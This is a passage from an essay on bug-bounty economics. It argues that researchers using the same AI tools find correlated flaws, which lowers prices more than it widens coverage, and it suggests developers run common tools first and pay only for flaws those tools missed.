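AI tools can let more people do skilled work, as Bynario's findings in macOS suggest. If such tools cut the lowest search cost in the $50,000 example from $4,000 to $1,000, an unlimited crowd's chance of success would rise from 89% to over 99.9%.

But that calculation assumes that each person searches independently. People with the same tool may find the same flaws, as Torvalds complained when duplicates reached the Linux security list. If ten people search independently and each has a 20% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 89%. If five of them use one tool and always succeed or fail together, the chance falls to 74%. If all ten do, it falls to 20%, the same as for one person.

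AI tools may therefore do more to lower prices than to widen coverage. If several firms can run the same tool at similar cost, even two bidders may keep the price of a routine test low. But hiring both will reveal little more than hiring one.

Before inviting anyone, the developer can run the common tools and fix the flaws they find. It can then tell researchers which tools it used and pay them for flaws that those tools missed. Fewer people will probably be able to earn a reward, so the developer may have to pay each of them more.
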